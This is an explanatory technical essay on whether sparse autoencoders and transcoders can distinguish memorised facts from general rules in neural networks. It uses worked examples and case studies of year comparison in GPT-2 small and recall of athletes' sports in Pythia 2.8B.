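# Separating memorisation from generalisation in neural networks using transcoders and sparse autoencoders

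## What is being separated, and how the two tools work

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. When a trained network gives a correct answer, its weights may hold that particular answer (memorisation) or implement a rule that covers the case (generalisation). Two tools for studying the insides of trained networks, the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder, might tell these apart. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity of one layer into a very large number of parts, and a transcoder does the same for a layer's computation. In both, only a few parts are active at once.

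To name a little-known athlete's sport, a language model needs to have memorised that fact, because the name gives little indication of the sport and the sports of a thousand other athletes don't help. Other prompts can be completed by applying a rule. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tests GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. A model that applies the rule that the second year must be later than the first can handle a start year that did not appear in such a sentence during training.

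Memorisation is storing a particular input-output relation in a way that does not help with unseen inputs. Generalisation is using a regularity learned from training examples to answer correctly on unseen inputs. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind applies the distinction to tasks. In a pure memorisation task, past examples give no advantage on a new one beyond the base rates of the answers, so a model can use only microfeatures (properties of one example or a tiny cluster) and has no helpful macrofeatures (properties that many examples share). *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the information a model contains. Information about the specific dataset counts as unintended memorisation, and information about the process that generated the data counts as generalisation. The difference matters because a model can memorise the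 answers to a task even when a general rule would solve it, so knowing the task is not enough to know what the network did.

Most real tasks mix memorisation and generalisation. Adding "s" forms most English plurals, but the plural of "child" has to be learned by heart; the DeepMind team calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb". Even matching athletes to their sports is not pure memorisation, since a surname gives some hint of the sport. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism they found in GPT-2 between memorisation and generalisation, and *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports both working together in one model. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if the two can be separated inside a network, developers could better predict when a model will cope beyond what it has memorised.

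### Layers, neurons and superposition

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that it revises block by block. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. The MLP layer multiplies the vector x by a matrix to get one number per neuron, then passes each number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A second matrix turns the neurons' values into an output of the same length as x. The block adds this output to x, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) write as x + MLP(x) in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The running sum is called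 the residual stream.

A neuron usually stands for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, and knowing which ones fired does little to explain why the network gave its answer.

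The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, and superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this by training a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

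An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features that use almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so this interference seldom causes problems, and a ReLU can filter out the small errors that remain. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that large language models are strongly in superposition and agree quantitatively with its toy model.

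A fact about one obscure athlete is about as rare as a feature can get, so memorised items are good candidates for this kind of packing. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same sort of toy network on limited datasets. Depending on the amount of data, the networks either overfitted and stored individual data points in superposition, or generalised and stored features in superposition. Because superposition occurs in both cases, one has to find out what the directions represent to tell memorisation from generalisation.

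Neurons can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2, about 0.69, if it fires for two. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

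### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on vectors recorded from the first, whose weights stay fixed. It takes an activation vector x and rebuilds it from a few parts out of a large stock:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activity of one latent. A latent has an encoder direction, a row of W_enc, which determines how active it is for a given x. It also has a decoder direction, a column of W_dec, which it adds to the rebuilt vector in proportion to its activity. The two b terms are constant offsets. The full set of latents is usually called a dictionary, and it normally has many more latents than x has entries. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

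The training loss has two terms:

SAE loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term on the left is the squared error of the reconstructed vector. The term on the right is the sum of all latent activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses, and it penalises the SAE for having many latents active. Some penalty like this is needed because the SAE has to recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one, and infinitely many long lists would fit. Recovery becomes possible if the long list is mostly zeros.

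*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly read latents as features that the model uses. It is safer to treat a latent as a *proposed* feature, because the loss rewards a sparse and accurate description of x regardless of what the network does with x afterwards. The parts of that description may not be parts of the network.

### The transcoder

Change the target and the SAE becomes a transcoder. The encoder still receives x, the input to an MLP layer, and the two equations keep their form, but the output y′ now has to match what the layer produces from x:

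Transcoder loss = ‖MLP(x) − y′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The transcoder imitates a layer called the target MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the two tools differ only in this training objective, though the transcoder's task is harder. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains why by comparing a transcoder with an SAE trained on the layer's output. The SAE receives its target as input and only has to find a sparse code for it, whereas the transcoder has to predict its target from x. To do so, it must find both the patterns in x that switch each part on and the vectors each part contributes to the output.

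An SAE describes what a vector contains, while a transcoder describes a step of computation. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an SAE latent for Polish surnames that sits before an MLP layer and, on one particular sentence, helps activate another latent after it. Finding out whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish ones always do, requires testing many inputs, because all the layer's neurons lie between the two latents. With transcoders in two different layers, an earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one on the same token is the earlier latent's activity times the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. This dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

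This is true of the transcoder, but not necessarily of the layer it replaces, because a transcoder can match the layer's outputs while computing them differently. A replacement's mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which it computes the outputs in the same way as the original layer.

Transcoders have quickly grown in size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer for the Qwen-3 models. It distinguishes per-layer transcoders, the kind described here, from cross-layer transcoders, which take one MLP layer's input and help predict the outputs of all downstream MLP layers.

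### Sparsity against error

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, usually one token. A low L0 keeps explanations short. The penalty in the two losses only approximates L0, because it depends on the latents' total activity rather than on how many are active. As a result, it shrinks every active latent. Suppose the right activity for a latent is 1 and λ is 0.2. At an activity of 1, the penalty is 0.2 and the error is 0, for a total of 0.2. At 0.9, the penalty is 0.18 and the error is 0.01, for a total of 0.19, so training settles on the lower activity.

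Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a TopK activation. The encoder computes all the activities, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The researcher therefore chooses L0 directly, and the loss is squared error alone. However, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent that is no longer among the k largest stops receiving a training signal, and so "dies". Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them.

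With any of these methods, fewer active latents generally mean a larger reconstruction error, which can be serious. Gao and colleagues built an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. When they replaced the real vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, describe this error as possible "dark matter", meaning features that no latent captures. The absence of a latent for some athlete is therefore only weak evidence that the network hasn't memorised a fact about them, because the fact may be held in the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

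### Three latents by hand

A small example shows how the penalty can shape the latents. A vocabulary has three words, each represented by a vector with two entries. The first entry is 1 if the word starts with L, and the second is 1 if it names an animal. An SAE with three latents can reconstruct all three vectors perfectly in at least two ways.

| Word | x | z with general latents | z with a "lion" latent |
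|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| tiger | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| lion | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

In the general solution, latent 1 has encoder direction (1, 0) and means "starts with L", latent 2 has (0, 1) and means "animal", and latent 3 is dead. In the other solution, the encoder directions are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), with an offset of −1 on latent 3. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For "lion", the three sums are 1 − 1 = 0, −1 + 1 = 0 and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Only latent 3 fires, and it adds (1, 1), which is the correct output.

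Both solutions have zero error, but the one with the lion latent has a lower loss. Its L0 is 1 and its total penalty over the three words is 3λ, compared with 4/3 and 4λ for the general solution. (If every decoder direction must have length 1, as in the set-up of Bricken and colleagues, the lion solution's penalty is about 3.41λ, which is still lower.) However, the "starts with L" latent no longer activates on "lion", even though the word starts with L. Paulo and colleagues discuss this pattern, called feature absorption, with "lion" as the example, and their noisy measurements show transcoders to be about as prone to it as SAEs.

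An MLP layer with two neurons now acts on x. One neuron copies the first entry of x and contributes (2, 0) times its value, and the other copies the second entry and contributes (0, 3) times its value. For "lion" the layer outputs (2, 3), the sum of these two separate effects. A TopK transcoder with k = 1, trained on this layer, can use only one latent per input. With only the general latents, it can reproduce just one of the two effects on "lion", which leaves a squared error of at least 4. Adding a lion latent with decoder direction (2, 3) reduces the error to zero on all three words. The transcoder therefore learns a lion latent, although the layer has nothing specific to lions. On other inputs, the transcoder's output can differ from the layer's. For x = (2, 1), the layer outputs (4, 3), but the transcoder keeps only its strongest latent, the lion latent at strength 2, and outputs (4,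 6).

### Three questions for every case

The question of storage, which is the one people care about, is whether the network stores the relation as a separate item in its own weights. An answer stored separately should be of no use for unseen inputs.

Breadth is whether the latent responds to one item or to many. This is much easier to check, by running a lot of text through the network and listing the inputs on which the latent fires.

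It can be unclear whether a latent reflects the network or the data and penalty used to train the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of some independent existence. They chose the SAE over more powerful methods partly because they worried that those methods might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many latents that fire on a large share of inputs have a function in the model, such as tracking position, even though they look like artefacts of training.

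A latent that fires on only one item may mean that the network has memorised that item, but it doesn't have to. In the overfitted toy networks of Henighan and colleagues, a latent for a single data point would be an accurate description. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) uses "spiky" activity, concentrated in a few units, to detect memorised training images in image generators. But those are the network's own units, not latents in a learned dictionary.

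The inference fails when a dictionary is used to describe the network, as the lion latent shows. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide SAE that may use only one latent at a time reconstructs every point perfectly by giving each its own latent. The result has no structure, and it would make any network look like pure memorisation. The DeepMind team observes that, even without a dictionary, one can rewrite each neuron as a lookup table over any finite set of inputs, and that this works just as well for a network that generalises. Because a description in terms of single items is always available, finding one is little evidence of memorisation.

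Evidence about storage has to come from the network itself. Researchers can test the network on unseen inputs, or they can use ablation, which means switching off a component to see how the output changes. Zero-ablation sets the component's activity to zero, and mean-ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Ablating a transcoder latent can give quite different results from ablating a neuron in the original layer. In the toy example, switching off the transcoder's latent 1 removes the output for "lamp" and leaves "lion" unchanged, as if the two words had nothing in common, but switching off the layer's first neuron removes the (2, 0) from the output for both words.

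## Comparing years in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, a transcoder appears to describe a rule in Hanna and colleagues' year-comparison task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". Dunefsky and colleagues returned to this task in 2024 to test a new way of tracing circuits, small sets of connected components that account for most of a model's performance on a task. Others had suggested training a sparse network to predict an MLP layer's output but had not explored the idea. Dunefsky and colleagues trained such networks on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and worked out how to read circuits from them.

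Later variants include skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output, and cross-layer transcoders, which are used to build attribution graphs that trace a model's computation on one prompt. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some had 262,000 latents in a layer, compared with 24,576 in the earlier GPT-2 small transcoders.

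### One factor from the input, one from the weights

The method rests on a short derivation. Take a latent j in a later layer, with encoder direction e_j and offset b_j. Its activity is

z_j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j)

where x is the residual stream at that point. Because x is a running sum, e_j · x splits into one term for each earlier layer. The term for an earlier MLP layer is e_j · MLP(x), where x now stands for that layer's own input. If a transcoder imitates the layer well, its output can stand in for MLP(x). That output is a sum of decoder directions d_i, each multiplied by the activity z_i of its latent, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant,

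e_j · MLP(x) ≈ Σ z_i(x) (d_i · e_j)

Latent i therefore contributes z_i(x) times (d_i · e_j). The first factor depends on the input, and the second depends only on the weights.

Suppose e_j is (2, 1) and b_j is −5. An earlier latent, A, has decoder direction (1, 2), so its link to j is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4. Another, B, has decoder direction (2, −1), which gives a link of 3.

| Input | z_A | z_B | A contributes | B contributes | Activity of j |
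|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The links of 4 and 3 are the same on every input. B matters more on the first input despite its weaker link, because it is more active there. On the third input A contributes 4, which is too little to overcome the offset, so j is inactive. The formula therefore explains j's activity only when j is active. A real transformer also rescales the residual stream before each layer. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this as multiplication by a number measured on each input.

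With SAEs, the layer's own neurons lie between the two latents, and a single neuron is enough to rule out a fixed link. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), and an SAE latent before the layer raises x₁ from 0 to 2. If x₂ is 0, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the latent. If x₂ is 2, the latent raises the output from 0 to 1, and if x₂ is 5, from 2 to 4. The same latent at the same strength therefore has an effect of 0, 1 or 2, depending on the rest of the input. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and an SAE latent typically involves a great many of them. One could average the effect over many inputs, but the average would not describe the effect on any particular input.

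The method also applies to tokens and attention heads. The dot product of a latent's encoder direction with a token's embedding (the vector that represents the token before the first layer) measures how strongly that token directly drives the latent. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these scores a de-embedding. For one latent in GPT-2 small's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were pieces of surnames, mostly Polish, such as "owsky" and "kowski". An attention head moves information from one token to another by multiplying it by a fixed matrix and then by an attention score, which depends on the input. Multiplying the earlier latent's decoder direction by the fixed matrix, then taking the dot product with the later latent's encoder direction, gives the part of their connection through the head that doesn't depend on the input. The method uses the attention scores without explaining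 how the model computes them.

### From the start year to the end year

Attention matters here because the start year appears several tokens before the model has to predict the end year. On a single prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues found a circuit that ran through one attention head in layer 9 to latents in the MLP of layer 10, the eleventh of the model's twelve layers. Hanna and colleagues had already studied this MLP's neurons and shown that the MLP was important.

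Dunefsky and colleagues then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", with YY from 00 to 99, and looked for the layer-10 latents whose activity varied most. They traced the strongest fixed links from first-layer latents to these latents through the attention head. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens in the de-embeddings of those first-layer latents. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this result is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

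For the three layer-10 latents that varied most, Dunefsky and colleagues compared two curves over the 100 possible values of YY. One shows how strongly each start year should drive the latent, according to the fixed links. The other shows the latent's direct effect on the score of each possible end year. The latents respond most to start years for which they raise the scores of later end years and lower the scores of earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that the layer works approximately through a small set of latents that fire on years in certain ranges and boost the years after them. Such a latent compares years only coarsely. For example, if it fired equally on start years from 30 to 40, it could not by itself determine whether 35 is an acceptable end year, because that depends on the exact start year. Several latents with different ranges could together approximate the exact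 rule more closely.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared latents with neurons by keeping the k of each that varied most, setting the rest to zero and measuring how well the model still did. Their score for a prompt is the total probability of end years later than the start year, minus the total probability of the other years. A model that put 90% on later years and 10% on the others would score 0.8. With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better than the neurons. A handful of latents recovered most of the original model's performance, but it took many more neurons to do the same.

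The 24th latent then caused a sharp drop in the score. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest this may be because it boosts all the end years by similar amounts. But an exactly equal boost wouldn't change the score, which only compares the years with each other, so the drop must come from the remaining differences between the boosts or from some indirect effect. Even the full transcoder scored lower than the original model.

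The advantage over neurons may also depend on how one uses the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. This does not necessarily contradict the GPT-2 result, since the models and tests differ, but it weakens any general claim that latents are closer to the computation than neurons are.

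### A rule or a table of a hundred years

Fixed weights are not evidence of generalisation, because a fixed connection can also store a single fact. For example, a latent that fires on one athlete's name and raises the score of "basketball" also has encoder and decoder directions, and its connections to other latents are just as constant.

A lookup table could even pass the whole year test. If the transcoder had 100 latents, one per start year, and each made the years after its own more likely, it would answer all 100 prompts correctly without using any regularity that the start years share.

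The results are evidence against a table of this sort. Five latents that each served one year would help with only five of the 100 prompts, but the score that a handful of latents recovered is an average over all 100. The curves for the top three latents also relate ranges of start years to what comes after them. We would expect this graded response from a rule, or at least from an approximate one.

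The first of two reasons for caution is that the latents could be broad because the dictionary is too small, since its 24,576 latents have to cover everything the layer does on every kind of text. A wider transcoder might have room for separate latents for individual years, even though the network would be the same. The broad latents in the smaller transcoder therefore don't prove that the network isn't a lookup table.

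The other reason is that Dunefsky and colleagues held out no years, and GPT-2's large web training set probably contained most eighteenth-century years in date ranges. A stronger test would train a model on text with certain start years removed from all date ranges, then check whether the same latents respond to those years and raise the right end years. If they did, and if switching off the corresponding computation in the original layer removed the effect, a memorised table would explain little of the behaviour. As it stands, the experiment makes a shared rule the more likely description of what the transcoder does, but Hanna and colleagues' more cautious verdict, somewhere between memorisation and generalisation, is still reasonable.

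### Working out latents blind

Seeing the text that activates a latent before analysing its circuit can bias the interpretation. To avoid this, Dunefsky and colleagues picked latents at random from a transcoder for the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and tried to work out what each responded to without seeing that text. They could use the latent's activity on prompts identified only by number, the circuits on those prompts and any of the fixed links. In seven of the nine case studies, they also did not allow themselves to look at which first-layer latents were active, because those mostly respond to single tokens and would reveal much of the prompt.

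One circuit showed a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. The researchers guessed that the latent fires on semicolons in academic citations, and its top examples confirmed this with text such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Of the nine guesses, they rated five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One of the successes was a prediction that a latent would be largely uninterpretable.

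Several of the wrong guesses misjudged how broadly a latent fires, which matters for telling a memorised item from a general rule. The circuit for one latent pointed to the word "biology" as a subject of study, but the latent also fired on chemistry, psychology and economics. The guess for another was past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but the latent fired only on forms of "caught".

That last latent also exposed an error in the transcoders. In the original model its activity was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball", so it distinguished two uses of "caught". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the activities were 16.45 and 9.00. Most of the difference was gone, so a circuit made of those transcoders' latents could not have properly explained how the model distinguished the two uses.

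Dunefsky and colleagues also directly compared the breadth of transcoder and SAE latents in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They shuffled together 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's inputs, then looked for a pattern in the text that most activated each one. They found an interpretable pattern for 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. Of these, they judged 6 transcoder latents and 16 SAE latents to be "context-free", meaning that they fired on one or two particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text.

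The 16 context-free latents are not a count of memorised items. One of them fired on "oc" in the middle of words, which occurs in many sentences and can be used by many different rules. The counts suggest that more of the SAE's latents than the transcoder's identify tokens, which makes some sense because the SAE has to represent the layer's input. But the counts come from one transcoder and one SAE, so we can't infer from them how often either tool finds single-token latents in GPT-2 small.

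### Interference in the fixed weights

Superposition causes trouble for anyone who wants to read a latent's role from its links, because the links inherit the interference between overlapping directions.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows how a network's weights can contain links that its task doesn't need. If the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged, the ideal link is 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the other four. With directions of length 1, neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, and the other pairs have about −0.81. Each feature therefore has four unneeded links, two of them nearly as strong as the real one. These do little harm while the features are rare, but they all appear in the table of fixed weights.

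Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this in networks that pack 100 features into 20 dimensions. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. One can instead delete a weight and see whether the network's loss goes up. Olah and colleagues call their results very preliminary and note that testing every weight this way would take too much computation in a large model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which weights to keep, and on a toy network from Olah and colleagues' note it reached a lower loss than the full network by leaving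 out harmful weights.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that the interference between them reinforces the signal instead of adding noise. A similar arrangement could help GPT-2 small compare years. If the directions for 41 and 42 overlap, a latent that responds to one will also respond to the other, as a graded comparison requires.

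In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The strongest direct link from the token "IN" to any output token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that link affected the prediction, it made the prediction worse. The path from "IN" to "utions" doesn't pass through a transcoder, so a poor dictionary can't be the cause of the link.

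Turner and colleagues also fitted a transcoder to the model's MLP. The largest links of one latent, which fires on Chinese text, made sense. But those of another, which fires on the ends of words in French and other European languages, pointed to Arabic script. They then ranked links by their effect on the model's output over a large amount of text. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, their unit of prediction error. Even so, roughly half of a random sample of links helped the model on average, so the real connections could not be reduced to a short list.

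In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a transcoder latent by the tokens its weights link it to unusually strongly, then run the model to confirm that those tokens activate it. They report that these descriptions match or exceed those of existing methods for latents that don't depend on context, but warn that weights alone can mislead for latents that do. The year latents depend on context, since they fire at the last token of the prompt because of a number that came earlier.

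Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply a similar idea to SAEs. They use only the weights to estimate which tokens activate a latent, which output tokens it promotes, and how it affects attention in the next layer. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens. To test such predictions in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed each tested latent on the prompt that activated it most. The score of the latent's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar latents without a coherent group. This is good evidence of what a latent does to the output, but it doesn't show how the model stores the information, because a latent that promotes "basketball" could take part in recalling one athlete or in applying a rule about many.

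It is also unclear whether the transcoder latents at the two ends of a link belong to the network at all. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some latents closely match a single neuron in the original layer, in both encoder and decoder directions. In later layers these often account for more than half of all latent activity. Only these latents reliably reappeared when the transcoder was retrained from a different random start. They also agreed with the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with a small change in each input. The other latents mostly did neither, so their fixed links may describe the transcoder better than the network. Dunefsky and colleagues examined the year latents in a single transcoder for layer 10. Retraining it from several random starts would help show which kind these latents are, and would take fairly little compute.

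## Recalling athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B

Recalling which sport an athlete plays is much closer to pure memorisation than comparing years is. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the open language model Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports. Their Google DeepMind study also introduced the distinction between microfeatures and macrofeatures. After six or seven person-months they largely gave up, and came to suspect that a memorised fact has no interpretable steps between question and answer.

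### Finding the layers that do the lookup

Google DeepMind's researchers put athletes' names from the public database Wikidata into prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia gave more than 50% probability to the correct sport, which was always baseball, basketball or American football. Some of these answers may be correct by chance. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for 1,000 athletes whose sport it hadn't learned, about 333 answers would be right, and the threshold would remove only those with a probability of 50% or less.

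Ablations suggested that the model recalls an athlete's sport in three stages. Two early attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) turn the combined name into a vector that contains the sport. Later attention heads, most importantly one in layer 16, move the sport to the end of the prompt.

The full model's accuracy on these athletes is 100% because of the filter. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with three dot products, one per sport, lowered it to 98%. The team also removed the text before the name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Accuracy was then 85% when they read off the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more MLP layers. Always naming the same sport would score about 33% if the three were equally common, so the five MLPs in layers 2 to 6 do most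 of the lookup.

These MLPs have about 50,000 neurons, far more than the table of sports seems to need. If the three sports are equally common, each answer carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and all 1,500 carry about 2,380 bits, or roughly 300 bytes. Each neuron reads from and writes to a vector of 2,560 numbers, so the five layers have about 256 million weights, over 100,000 for every bit. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that 1,500 facts are far too few to determine the behaviour of 50,000 neurons. The layers presumably store much more than sports.

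### Two hypotheses about the neurons

To recall an athlete's sport, the model needs the combination of first name and surname. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this doesn't imply that someone called Michael Duncan did. A single neuron can detect a combination. For example, ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Google DeepMind first hypothesised that many neurons work like this, each detecting several athletes directly from their names and outputting every fact the model has stored about them.

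If so, the five MLPs should work in parallel, and cutting the connections between them should do little harm, but it reduced performance significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, but when the team ablated neurons one at a time, the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan were mostly unrelated to each other.

They also tested where the model combines the two names. For each neuron, they took its average activity on "Michael Jordan", subtracted its average activity on other Michaels and on other Jordans, and added its average activity on people with neither name. The result is 0 for a neuron that just adds up evidence from the two names and 1 for the neuron in the example. Among the neurons that directly affect the predicted sport, a median of only about 23% of this quantity came from the neuron's own nonlinear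 function. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have done much of the combining.

Under the second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", earlier layers give every full name its own nearly random vector, a hash, which later layers match to a sport. Hashing could help separate the names because the five MLPs receive roughly the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan therefore have about the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so a neuron that takes these sums as input and fires on the first two people must also fire on at least one of the others.

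A linear classifier trained to identify the sport of some athletes and tested on others improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a marked rise between layers 4 and 5. Under pure hashing, the sport would be impossible to read until the lookup began. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, which shouldn't happen if the early layers scramble all names alike. A weaker version of the hashing hypothesis, in which the hashing layers also contain some information about the sport, fits these results, but the team concedes that it is extremely hard to falsify.

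One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It was more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fired on "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", and part of its role was to amplify evidence of baseball that earlier layers had already produced. An intermediate state can therefore be meaningful, but this one mostly represented the answer itself, the athlete's sport.

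### Why pure lookup may have no steps to find

Google DeepMind's explanation for the failure starts from the idea that a pure memorisation task has no helpful macrofeatures, since a helpful one would also work for unseen athletes. For example, many athletes have the first name George, but this doesn't determine their sport. The feature "plays basketball" would give the answer, but the model only has it after looking up the athlete's sport.

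That leaves microfeatures, such as "is LeBron James". On any finite list of athletes, one can write a neuron exactly as a weighted sum of them:

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

The weights are just the neuron's outputs on each athlete. The next layer receives sums of such lists, and training only has to make the final sums come out right. Suppose a network answers "basketball" whenever two neurons add up to more than 2.5:

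| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | 0 | 3 | basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | 1 | 2 | not basketball |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 3 | 3 | basketball |

Judge's value is between those of the two basketball players on each neuron, so only the sum of the two neurons, and no threshold on either one alone, separates him from them. There is no better description of what neuron 1 represents than its column in the table.

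In a network that generalises, a neuron's column can have a better description than a list of its values. For a neuron in an image classifier, "responds to vertical edges on the left" is much shorter than a list of its values on every image, and it also covers new images. According to the DeepMind team, no such description exists for a pure memorisation task, so the usual way of explaining a network, as a graph of operations on meaningful intermediate values, can only reproduce the table itself.

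This argument is convincing about the *meaning* of intermediate states, but a network could still be organised in a way that people can understand. The team suggests, for example, that each neuron might be a weak, independent classifier, with the network adding up their outputs. They saw no efficient way to search through hypotheses of this type. They also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, and found these no easier to interpret than Pythia. LawrenceC, a commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post, reports that the team left these experiments out of the write-up because the results were uniformly negative, so readers can't judge how thorough the search was.

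### What a sparse dictionary would add

The argument applies to latents as much as to neurons. A transcoder with one latent per athlete would reproduce all 1,500 answers, but it wouldn't explain how the network stores them, because it would fit a network that gives each athlete a neuron just as well as one that spreads each athlete over thousands of neurons. It also wouldn't be a compact description, because 1,500 latents with two directions of 2,560 numbers each would need 7.68 million numbers to encode 2,380 bits of answers.

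A smaller dictionary has to group athletes. With 100 latents and one active at a time, each would cover 15 athletes on average. If the dictionary describes the vectors before the lookup, the groups will probably follow similarities between names, which carry little information about sport. If it describes the vectors after the lookup, the groups may just be the three sports, and any finer grouping would be arbitrary with respect to sport.

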